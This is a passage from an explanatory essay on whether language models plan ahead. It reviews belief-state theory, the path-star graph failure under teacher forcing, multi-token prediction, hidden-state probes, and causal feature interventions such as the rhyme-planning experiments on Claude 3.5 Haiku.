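Suppose the first token is 1. S₀ can't have produced it. S₁ produces a 1 every time, so it contributes 1/3, and the machine is now in S_R. S_R produces a 1 half the time, so it contributes 1/6, and the machine is now in S₀. These add up to 1/2, and dividing by the total gives 2/3 for S_R and 1/3 for S₀. If the next token is 0, the same procedure leaves S₀ and S₁ equally likely. In general, if η is the belief state as a row of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of chances that the machine emits x while moving from one state to another, the update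 is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / ( η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1** )

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total probability of seeing x.

| Tokens seen so far | Belief (S₀, S₁, S_R) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

After either "1, 0" or "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A model that treated the two cases as the same would have no extra loss on that token, but it would have extra loss on the following one, which is certain to be 0 in one case and probably 1 in the other. Shai and colleagues argue that any difference between two beliefs about the whole future may eventually become a difference in the prediction of some next token, so a model that minimises its loss has to preserve that difference.

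A theorem establishes this for recurrent networks, which carry only a fixed-size summary from one token to the next. A transformer could in principle discard the difference and recompute it from the earlier tokens when it matters. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, and present their claim about transformers as a hypothesis to test.

They trained small transformers on the output of such machines and fitted a linear map from the hidden states to the correct belief states. One machine, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, and its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. The map recovered this fractal from the 64 numbers in the final hidden state. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the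 pairing between inputs and belief states, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so a linear map could not have produced the fractal from just any set of points.

Another machine is a better test of anticipation. It emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token. The transformer still represented these belief states separately in its hidden states, which predicting the next token alone would not require. The distances between them in the hidden states matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

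For this machine, however, Shai and colleagues could recover the belief states only by combining the hidden states of all layers, not from the final layer or any other single layer. They had expected something like this, since the final layer only has to produce the next-token prediction and can discard the rest. Representing a distinction that doesn't affect the next token looks like pre-caching. But the network might compute the distinction as an intermediate step towards the next-token prediction and leave it in the middle layers, which would make it a breadcrumb. One way to find out would be to train a network myopically on the same machine.

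The machines had three to five states and emitted two or three different tokens. For ordinary language, a full belief state would need more numbers than a hidden state has. A language model could therefore hold only a compressed version, and the theory doesn't yet specify what information that version would keep. The fitted map is also a kind of probe, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses the belief state to update its predictions. Under the definitions in the previous section, representing the belief state is anticipation rather than planning here, because the future of the 0, 1, random pattern doesn't depend on anything the model decides.

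### A task where teacher forcing gives too much away

The gradient argument shows that later losses can reward early computation, but training may not find the right early computation. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed their path puzzle, the path-star graph, as a simple case where training fails to find it.

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small graph that one can solve by hand. Three paths lead out from node 4:

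- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model's input lists the nine connections in shuffled order rather than path by path (9 to 1, 10 to 6, 8 to 2, 2 to 7, 1 to 3, 4 to 8, 4 to 5, 5 to 10, 4 to 9), followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 7. The correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7.

Under teacher forcing, the model makes each prediction with the correct earlier nodes in view:

| Correct answer so far | Next node | What is enough to find it |
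|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Find out which of 9, 8 and 5 leads to 7 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Look up the connection that starts at 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Look up the connection that starts at 2 |

The last two rows need a single lookup and no knowledge of the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. Here the cues come from the correct prefix. A model that has learned the lookup gets every node right except 8, where it can only guess among three. Its loss for the whole answer is then log 3, or about 1.1, all from that one token.

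To reduce the loss further, the model has to work out that 2 comes before 7 and 8 comes before 2, and therefore that 8 is the right way to leave node 4. Each of these steps is also a simple lookup, in the other direction. But getting only one of them right does not lower the loss. If the model traces back correctly from 7 to 2 and then goes wrong, its guess at the first node is still no better than chance. The later nodes in the answer spell out the chain it has to trace, and they might have guided it if it had not already learned the easy lookup.

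Bachmann and Nagarajan use this to estimate the task's difficulty. If solving the task takes l sequential steps, and the model could use any of C operations at each step, there are Cˡ combinations, and only one reduces the loss. With 10 operations and 4 steps, there are 10,000 combinations. They prove that learning takes time exponential in l, under assumptions that include the model having no useful bias about which operations to try. They acknowledge that the assumptions could fail for this task. All the backward steps are the same operation, so a model inclined to repeat one operation would have only C possibilities to try.

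The experiments were nonetheless clear-cut. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs, with node names drawn from 100 numbers, and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Here are the results for GPT-2 Large, the biggest of the three, as the percentage of correct answers:

| Graph | Ordinary training | First node only | Whole answer without the correct prefix | Answer in reverse order |
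|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, the model was only as accurate as a random choice among the paths. The other two models, one of them a recurrent network called Mamba, did about as badly, so the problem isn't specific to transformers. To check that the models had learned the lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan put a randomly chosen first node in the answer and let the model continue. On graphs with up to 10 paths, the models followed the path from that node at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

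The task isn't hard in itself. As the last column shows, if the model writes the path from the goal back to the start, every step is a lookup and accuracy is nearly perfect. When writing forward, the model goes wrong at the first step, but if someone supplies the right first node, it completes the path almost without error. This failure is therefore different from the compounding of errors that LeCun described.

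### How much of the failure is due to teacher forcing

The "first node only" column is a problem for a simple version of the explanation. In those runs the model never had to predict the rest of the path, so it couldn't have learned the easy lookup, and it still failed. Bachmann and Nagarajan take this to support their account, in which the lookup does harm only by using up the training signal from the later nodes, leaving the model with a first node that is hard to learn alone. Frydenlund, who got the same result with smaller models, thinks this shifts the puzzle to why the model can't learn from the goal, which is in the prompt and determines the answer.

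His experiments suggest that the format of the prompt partly explains why training fails. He trained a small six-layer model 11 times for each setup. No run solved the task when the connections were fully shuffled. When he shuffled the order of the paths but kept each path's connections together, all the runs succeeded on graphs with two paths, but only 1 in 11 did on graphs with four or five. When he also moved the start and goal in front of the graph, every run succeeded at every size he tried. All the runs used ordinary teacher forcing, and the easy lookup was available throughout.

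The order matters because a language model's hidden states can depend only on earlier tokens. If the goal comes last, the model has to process the whole graph without any information about which path it needs. If the connections are shuffled, "2 to 7" may come before or after "8 to 2", and the model needs different rules for joining them in each case. Neither problem has much to do with the next-token training objective.

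Frydenlund also found that the models were learning coincidental associations. Two graphs in the training data almost never have the same nodes, so a model can associate a goal with irrelevant features of its graph. To prevent this, he added copies of each graph with a different goal and the answer for that goal. The number of successful runs rose from 1 to 10 out of 11 when the paths were kept together, the goal was at the end and each graph had four paths.

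Even with the extra copies, the ordinary language-model design still failed on fully shuffled graphs, but the copies did help an encoder-decoder model, in which every token of the prompt can draw on every other. With teacher forcing and two extra copies per graph, 5 of 11 runs solved shuffled graphs with three paths, though none solved larger ones. Those five runs show that teacher forcing doesn't always prevent a model from learning the task. An encoder-only model did much better, solving nearly every case. However, its training hid random parts of the answer, often including the node that the easy lookup depends on, so its success supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument at least as much as it undermines it.

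Frydenlund also proved that an ordinary language-model transformer can represent a solution, by writing one in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The simplest solutions need more layers as the paths get longer. So these models fail because training doesn't find a solution that exists. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), he reports that they can also learn the task if the training is changed. He blames the failure on excess supervision, meaning that the correct prefix makes most of the answer too easy to predict. This brings him closer to Bachmann and Nagarajan on the cause of the failure, though he rejects the idea that these models can't learn the task.

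The implications for ordinary text are less clear. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a story in which Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to have been a double agent who failed on purpose. The story's writer had to think of the explanation before writing the betrayal, but a model in training sees the betrayal first and can predict much of the explanation from it by simple deduction. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that such a model would learn to write arbitrary twists and then contrive reasons for them, but they didn't test this and list the extension to ordinary text as an open question. In an FAQ about the work, Nagarajan concedes that the striking version of the failure requires paths that don't branch, whereas language branches constantly. Frydenlund doubts that the problem extends to tasks where the model doesn't have to rebuild a structure from shuffled pieces.

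I think the point about branching is strong, and the carrot couplet shows why. On the path-star graph, a vague idea of the route doesn't help. In the couplet, a vague association between carrots and rabbits makes "hunger" a little more likely, which slightly reduces the loss, and a sharper idea of the last word reduces it a little further. Training can therefore improve the preparation in small steps. As on the graph, the later words become easier to predict once the correct earlier ones are in view, but the earlier words still provide some signal of their own. I would expect next-token training to do worst where a choice depends on a long chain of exact steps and an almost correct chain is no better than a guess, as in some puzzles and proofs.

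### Training on more than the next token

If the correct prefix reveals too much of the answer, one remedy is to remove it. Bachmann and Nagarajan did this in what they call teacherless training, which produced the fourth column of the results for GPT-2 Large. They replaced the answer in the model's input with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every node from only the graph, the start and the goal. On the small graph above, it would have to predict 8, 2 and 7 without seeing any of them.

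This makes each node in the answer a hint for finding the one before it. The 7 is easy because it is the goal. Once the model can produce the 7, finding the 2 takes one backward lookup, and finding the 8 takes one more. Each step reduces the loss separately, so the model can learn the chain one step at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan tracked the accuracy at each node during training and found that the later nodes did improve first. A model that works this way has to compute the rest of the path in its hidden states to produce the first node, which would be substantial implicit planning.

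But teacherless training was unreliable. GPT-2 Large went from chance to at least 97.8% on four of the six graph shapes and scored zero on the other two, where the paths were too long or too many. A small transformer trained from scratch learned only the easiest shape, and Mamba learned none. In most of the failures the model couldn't fit its training data, presumably because it no longer had an easy part of the task to learn first. On three-digit addition, teacherless training needed fewer examples than ordinary training but slightly more than training on reversed digits.

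Reversal is limited in a different way, because someone has to know in advance that the task is easier backwards. Addition, where carries move from right to left, and path-star graphs are both easier backwards, but language in general is not. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite a finding by Papadopoulos and colleagues that models predict text less well in reverse.

Multi-token prediction is a milder change that keeps the correct prefix. Gloeckle and colleagues proposed it for large language models in 2024. In the usual version, the model predicts the next K tokens from each position, and the loss becomes

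loss = −Σ_t Σ_{k=1}^{K} log p( token t+k | tokens 1 to t )

With K = 1 this is ordinary next-token training. With K = 3, the hidden state at node 4 in the small graph has to support predictions of 8, 2 and 7, which restores the same series of hints. A short window wouldn't help with a long path, though. If the path has 20 nodes and the model predicts only two or three ahead, every node in the window is about as hard to find as the first, and the node next to the goal, which is easy to find, is outside the window.

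Shai and colleagues point out that perfect multi-token prediction requires the same belief states as perfect next-token prediction, because a belief state already covers the entire future. They expect training on multiple tokens to change which layers hold this information. It may also change how close an imperfect model gets to those belief states. The case for multi-token prediction therefore depends on what models learn in practice, as it does on the path-star graph.

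The effect seems to be smaller on less extreme tasks. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained models with both objectives on an artificial grammar, path-finding problems and natural text. They compressed the hidden states into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes for the text so far contained about the codes for later text. In models trained to predict several tokens at a time, the information was modestly less concentrated on the next token, but the task made more difference than the objective. Next-token training also produced hidden states with information beyond the next token when the task required it, whereas the information was mostly about the next token when local grammar was enough.

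## What hidden states reveal about text not yet written

Researchers have recovered information about later text from the hidden states of trained language models, from the next few words to the topic of the next paragraph. These results show anticipation, but they don't establish planning, because a probe can succeed without a plan in at least three ways. The later text may be so predictable that any sensible guess would be right. The hidden state may hold a copy of something in the prompt that also shapes the later text. Or the probe may have learned to work out the later text from information that the model keeps for other reasons.

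### A few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the coming text a single hidden state contains. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" and then "York". It predicts "New" from the hidden state at "in", and the researchers tested whether that state also contains "York".

"Future Lens" tests whether a single hidden state encodes several of the tokens that follow. One method was a linear probe. Another was to transplant the state into the same model while it processed unrelated text, and see whether it then wrote the original continuation, such as "New York". Ordinary text such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" brought out little, so "Future Lens" also used an artificial ten-token prompt, trained to make the transplanted state easier to decode.

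They tested the methods on 1,000 positions in the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J. The trained prompt recovered the model's choice for the token after next just over 48% of the time. A baseline that only counts which tokens follow which scored 20.1%, and the linear probes scored about 25% at the layer where the trained prompt did best. The trained prompt has an advantage over the probes because it uses GPT-J's own later layers as a decoder, and these layers may perform part of the computation that leads from the state at "in" to "York".

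The test also favoured predictable text. Pal and colleagues sampled only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and they gave the decoder the correct tokens in between, so it already had "New" as input when it had to produce "York". The method was right 26% of the time when GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% of the time when the probability was above 90%. Multi-token names like "New York City" weren't the main reason for the success, though, since accuracy on them was slightly lower, at 44%.

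Ma and Rui's control on ordinary text suggests how quickly this kind of information fades. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, trained the probes on 1,000 of them, and counted a prediction as right if the actual token was among the probe's top five. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than token frequencies at any layer of the three models. They did far better on the couplets, where the rhyme word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average.

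Hidden states may still contain information about text eight tokens away. A probe trained on 1,000 passages has little data for learning to choose among a whole vocabulary, and the exact token is hard to predict. A model might represent that its next sentence will be about rent without representing whether the eighth token will be "the" or "a".

### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked for broader properties of this kind. They recorded hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a small neural network with one hidden layer to predict six properties of the response:

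| Property | What the model had to do | What the probe predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer a general request | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | Number of steps |
| Character | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal | Which of four animals |
| Answer choice | Explain briefly, then choose one of five options | The option chosen |
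| Confidence | Analyse a hard multiple-choice question, then answer | Whether the answer was right |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a claim, then agree or disagree | Whether the model's verdict was right |

The experiments covered eight models with seven or eight billion parameters, half of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones for the fine-tuned models, and less strongly for the others. On the remaining four properties, the probes did better than random guessing for both kinds of model. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though less accurately, so they had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset.

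Random guessing is a weak baseline because the prompt provides a lot of information about the response. A request to explain the causes of a war will get a longer answer than a request for a capital city, and a hard maths problem will usually take more steps than an easy one. Someone who had read a few thousand of the model's answers could predict the length of the next one fairly well from the request alone. A probe can do the same if the hidden state represents the kind of request, even if the model has not yet determined the length. A predictor given only the text of the prompt would be a stronger baseline.

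Dong and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. Their probes for length and number of steps did poorly on the early layers, where hidden states are closest to the words of the prompt, and best on the middle ones. So the network computes something that makes the length easier to predict, but that could be an estimate of how hard the problem is, which a model needs for other purposes too.

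Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers before writing them. These estimates were much less accurate than the probes' predictions, and those from models without fine-tuning barely correlated with the real lengths. They conclude that the models encode more about their plans than they can report. However, the probes were trained on many pairs of prompts and response lengths, while the models had at most a few examples in the prompt, so the probes may have been more accurate simply because they had more data on how long such answers tend to be.

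In another experiment, they applied the probes for animals and for correct answers at later points in the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as the model starting with a plan, then writing more locally, word by word, then forming a clearer plan as the context fills up. But the probes were trained on hidden states from the end of the prompt. If the model stores the same information in a different form in the middle of a sentence, the probes would be less accurate there even if the model had lost none of it.

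Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added a causal test. They gave models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and kept the cases, usually 600 or more, where a model introduced one of its four most common animals. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe had an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. (F1 measures accuracy. A perfect score is 1, and guessing among four animals gives about 0.25.) The probe scored near 0.6 on two of the Qwen3 models and below 0.5 on the others.

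Then they paired prompts that had led to different animals, and replaced the hidden states at every layer for the last token of one prompt with those from the other. If these states determine the animal, a story that had introduced a fox should now introduce the other story's animal. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model they tested. In more than 70% of cases the animal didn't change.

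This is good evidence that the states the probe reads do little to determine the animal. It doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere, because the rest of the prompt stayed in place and the model could still use it. Hanna and Ameisen note that the intervention worked better on Llama-3-8B than on the other models, and that altering a plan spread over several features might require changing all of them. Still, they doubt that the models plan the animal, partly because the words before it are generic. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox" ran into the garage, but those adjectives would fit many other animals.

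Dong and colleagues don't claim to have shown that these representations influence the response, and they call that question a primary challenge for future work. So the two papers disagree mainly about the definition of planning.

### The topic of the next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole paragraphs from hidden states. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to a million short texts and saved its hidden states at the breaks between paragraphs. They used two decoders. The first was a copy of the model with an almost empty context. They inserted the saved states at a paragraph break and let the copy write what came next. The second was a linear map trained to turn the saved states into a 1,024-number summary of the next paragraph, which a separate program, SONAR, converted to text.

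They compared the results with the paragraph that the model had really written, using a standard measure of similarity in meaning and a language model as judge:

| Source of the text | Average similarity | On a related subject or closer |
|---|---|---|
| Empty context | 0.20 | 4% |
| Copy of the model with the saved states | 0.43 | 43% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76% |
| Full context, written again | 0.82 | 99% |

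In another comparison, the model scored 0.50 when given an empty context plus the first five tokens of the real paragraph, so the saved states were about as useful as those five tokens. They contained much less about specifics. The judge found shared details with some supporting facts in 15% of paragraphs from the copy and 3% from the linear map, compared with 79% when the model rewrote the paragraph with the full context.

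Information copied from the prompt could explain much of this. Each prompt specified a type of text, a title and a list of topics to include. If attention carries the title to the paragraph break, either decoder can produce something on a related subject, and the empty context is a poor comparison because it lacks the title. A better comparison would be a model given the title and the previous paragraph but none of the saved states. The copy of the model needs no training, so it can't learn the task as a probe can. But it is a capable language model, and if the states contain only the information that the text is about volcanoes, it can still write a plausible paragraph about them.

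Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information, so by their definition these results count as evidence of planning. They acknowledge that a complex probe might infer plans that aren't there.

An experiment with Google's Gemma-2-9B suggests that the model does little to prepare for a new paragraph before reaching it. Researchers had it write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and decoded its hidden states around the break. Over 20 pairs, the decoded output's similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. While the model writes about blockchain, its current hidden state apparently holds little about architecture. It doesn't need to if the prompt names both topics, because the model can look up the second one when it gets there. The prompt named both in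 a related experiment, where the model had to write about house cleaning and then about either kidney disease or monster trucks.

A plan for the whole text was harder to find. A linear map applied to the hidden states at the end of the prompt produced outlines that matched the subject of the real one at least moderately 54% of the time, but only 24% of the outlines shared even basic details with it. This might reflect the limits of a three-billion-parameter model or of the linear map.

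### How far ahead, and how many paths

A probe's score depends on what the probe can learn as well as on what the hidden states contain. To avoid this problem, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used no probe when they compared grammar and path-finding tasks. They compressed the hidden states, which have too many numbers for a direct comparison, into codes:

1. An encoder network turns the hidden states of the text so far, from every layer except the last, into one vector.
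2. The program replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, and the entry's number becomes the code. A decoder network tries to rebuild the hidden states from the entry, which trains the code to keep the main differences between them.
3. A second network of the same kind gives a code to the last-layer hidden state behind each later token.
4. The researchers count how often each pair of codes occurs together, and calculate their mutual information.

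If a is a code for the text so far and b is a code for a later token, the mutual information is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ]

The measure is zero if knowing one code doesn't help to predict the other. Compression discards information, so the absolute values mean little. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore divide each value by the largest in its experiment and compare only the relative sizes.

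The models had the architecture of the smallest GPT-3. On the grammar task, where mostly local rules determine which tokens may follow, the information shared between hidden states and future tokens had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens ahead. It didn't fade in the same way on the path-finding task, where the model received the connections of a graph in random order and had to write a path between two given nodes. On paths with two intermediate nodes, the hidden states of the prompt contained more information about the second than about the first. This could mean that the model worked backwards from the goal, but the node next to the goal is also easier to find.

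Part of this contrast may come from the tasks. A graph with two correct paths leaves only two possible answers, while a grammar usually allows many continuations, so a later node is more predictable from the prompt than a later word. Compression doesn't solve the problem of copied information either, because the first code summarises hidden states at every position in the prompt, including those in the early layers, which are still close to the words themselves.

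Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used the same graphs to test whether hidden states also hold information about alternatives to the path the model writes. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, with no nodes in common. When the model had written one correct path, they compared how much information the prompt's hidden states shared with the other correct path and with the decoy. For models with ordinary next-token training, the ratio of the first amount to the second was 7.6 on four-node paths, where the models solved 92% of the problems, and 1.45 on six-node paths, where they solved 60%.

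A ratio above one means the hidden states distinguish an unwritten correct path from a wrong one, which a copy of the list of connections wouldn't do. But a high ratio can also come from very little information about the decoy. As with "rabbit" and "habit", holding two options isn't evidence that the model compares them, since it could mark every node between the start and the goal.

### Words that the model never writes

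*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a way of reading hidden states that doesn't involve training a probe on later text. It measures how a small change to the hidden state at layer l and position t affects the final hidden state at the same position and at every later position t′, then averages over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

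Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix, then converting the result to token scores as the model does after its last layer, gives a list of words that such a state tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. The averaging is meant to pick out words that the state makes more likely in general, whether or not the model writes them in this text.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the list of words decoded from its hidden states included "thoughts" and "consciousness", and also "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed. In the last few layers, the list changed to the next token. "Halfway" and "done" appear in neither the prompt nor the response, so the list can't be just a copy of the prompt or a prediction of the next word.

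However, the model never wrote these words, so the example shows that hidden states can hold content that stays unsaid, not that they hold content for later use in the text. Anthropic reports that such representations causally affect performance on some tasks. Once "France" is active, for example, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. This is stronger evidence of use than a probe can give, but "France" is an intermediate step in answering a question rather than a later output, so the result doesn't show forward planning.

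## Experiments on choosing a later word and writing towards it

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect in its hidden states, so researchers test for planning by changing those states and looking at what the model writes. The easiest plans to test are for a single word, when the model has to choose its next word to suit the one after it.

### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen ran such tests on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For "a" and "an" they used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". About three quarters of the descriptions call for "a", so a model that always writes "a" would score quite well on average. To account for this, they counted each article separately. They did the same for "is" and "are" with 360 small subtraction problems, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left.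 Now there".

All the models did well on the common forms, "a" and "are". They differed on the rarer ones:

| Parameters | "an", where it is correct | "is", where it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never chosen | Fails |
| 4 billion | Sometimes chosen | Just below chance |
| 8 billion | Chosen more often | Always chosen |
| 14 billion | Chosen over 80% of the time | Always chosen |

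The small models can subtract when they have to write the number, but the result doesn't influence their choice of verb one word earlier. Every model gives the right number when the prompt already contains the correct verb. If the verb is wrong, the small models still give the right number almost every time and write things like "there are 1 dog", while the 14-billion-parameter model often changes the number to match the verb.

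Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that might represent the planned word. They counted a feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either made the planned word more likely or responded to that word in at least five of the ten examples that activated it most strongly. For the accounting sentence, the largest model's attribution graph runs from "accountant" features through features that promote "a" or "an" to the output "an".

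Where a model had chosen the right article, they set these planning features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. Where it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the models with four and eight billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither zeroing nor boosting the planning features did much where "a" was correct. A model can write "a" by default, so it needs information about the noun mainly when the default is wrong.

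The planning features work largely through other features. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether they instead act directly on the output. The word "accountant" often follows "an", so the vector for an "accountant" feature might point slightly towards "an". Boosting the feature would then raise the score of "an" directly, without the network working out which article fits. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all the other features at their original values, so that any effect had to reach the output directly. The effects became much weaker, and boosting now did harm about as often as good.

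They also boosted the same features while the models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. This is more evidence against a direct link from noun to article. It also means that an active "accountant" feature makes a model prepare for the word only when the context already calls for an article.

The models with four and eight billion parameters had far fewer planning features active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. Boosting the planning features they did have often fixed the error, so their main problem seems to be that they don't represent the noun strongly enough in time.

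The ability carries over unevenly to other languages. On the Spanish articles "el" and "la", no model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it. The models had few planning features for this task, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, nouns take measure words, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the features for one noun with those for another, the measure word changed to match in 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest, though they used only ten sentences. They conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, for tasks that are common enough in training, rather than acquiring one general planning mechanism.

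Maar and colleagues found the same kind of effect in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that hinted at one or the other. They made steering vectors from the two sets of questions in the same way as for rhymes, and added them near the end of new questions. In every model, steering towards nouns that start with a consonant, such as "whale", made "a" more common and "an" less common, and steering the other way had the opposite effect.

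This doesn't conflict with the failure of the smallest Qwen models, because a model can give "an" more probability without making it the most likely word. The noun was harder to control. Steering often produced the target noun on neutral questions, such as which large mammal is endangered. When a question strongly hinted at a different noun, though, steering produced the target only a fraction as often as asking about the target did. Maar and colleagues suggest that the plan for the answer is spread over several positions. But the hints were also still in the prompt, where the model could attend to them from later positions.

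A harder version with "is" and "are" gave more mixed results. Gemma3 27B answered questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with each answer starting "Now there". For questions whose answer was 1, steering towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 53% of cases, but the number never became 3. For questions whose answer was 3, steering towards 1 rarely worked, although on the keys question it produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. The model never wrote "1" when the researchers put "is" in the prompt without steering, so the steering vector must have contained some information about the number itself. The failure to produce 3 suggests that in other cases the vector contained little more than "singular" or "plural".

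### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani and colleagues looked for longer plans in Gemma-2-2B. They used the test described earlier, in which suppressing a feature has to change the next token and a token on the way to the later one, and remove the later token. Of 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned model could solve, they could classify the model as planning on 13 and improvising on 11. They couldn't classify some of the others because the later token was already in the prompt, so the model might have been copying it, or because suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense.

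In one exercise, the model has to write a program that finds the largest number that can be made from a list of digits. Its solution begins by sorting the list with `digits.sort()`. A feature that promotes "sort" is active before the model writes "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the program began with `max_num =` instead, never sorted the list and failed its tests. This looks like a short plan, because the model has to write "digits" before it can write ".sort".

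Another of their examples is less convincing. The model writes a formula for the tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on) that contains the factor `(n+2)`. The earliest feature they identify as planning for the "2" is in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description, about 160 tokens before the formula. Suppressing it made the model write a recursive function that failed. But the network can hardly have computed the formula after a single layer. The feature may do something more general that the rest of the solution relies on.

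The researchers also gave the 24 exercises to the base version of the model, which hadn't been tuned to follow instructions. It solved all 11 exercises on which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model planned. On the tetrahedral numbers, the base model had a feature for the right token, "2", and another for "-", which led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the "-" feature, the model wrote the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning improves a model's choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. The comparison is a little unfair to the base model, because the researchers had selected exercises that the tuned model could solve. The 13 planning exercises may also have been harder.

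They also gave the tuned model the carrot couplet, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed their test at any of the steps they checked before the final word. Some features responded to sounds and others to words that express compulsion, such as "must", but those that promoted "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write that word. A model can thus produce a good rhyme for "grab it" without choosing the rhyme in advance.

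### The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to complete the same couplet in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues describe roughly these steps:

1. At the end of the first line, features respond to the sound of "grab it".
2. At the line break, these activate features for words that would rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit". The model hasn't written any of the second line yet.
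3. As the model writes "His hunger was like", the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which are usually active before phrases like "like a". These make "like" more probable.
4. The line continues with "a starving rabbit".

In the third step, the network uses the last word to choose an earlier one, so this step could show backward planning. To test it, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison to a rabbit was gone, and the adjective had changed to suit "habit". If the model had chosen its rhyme only at the end of the line, the middle would not be expected to change like this.

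They also added features for words that the model wasn't considering. With "green" features added at the line break, it ended the line on "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". To see how general this was, they added "green" or "rabbit" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line on the chosen word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", and with "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

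Some of the published lines are more forced. A poem about a bot named Claude continued with "who tried to be helpful and green", where "green" fits the grammar but not the meaning. One of the lines for "rabbit" ends on "a timid hare", so the features may represent the idea of the animal as well as the particular word.

This is the best evidence that a language model can pick a word and then write a line towards it. "Rabbit" isn't in the prompt, so the model can't have copied it, and the first line doesn't settle the choice between "rabbit" and "habit". The same features control both the ending and the words before it.

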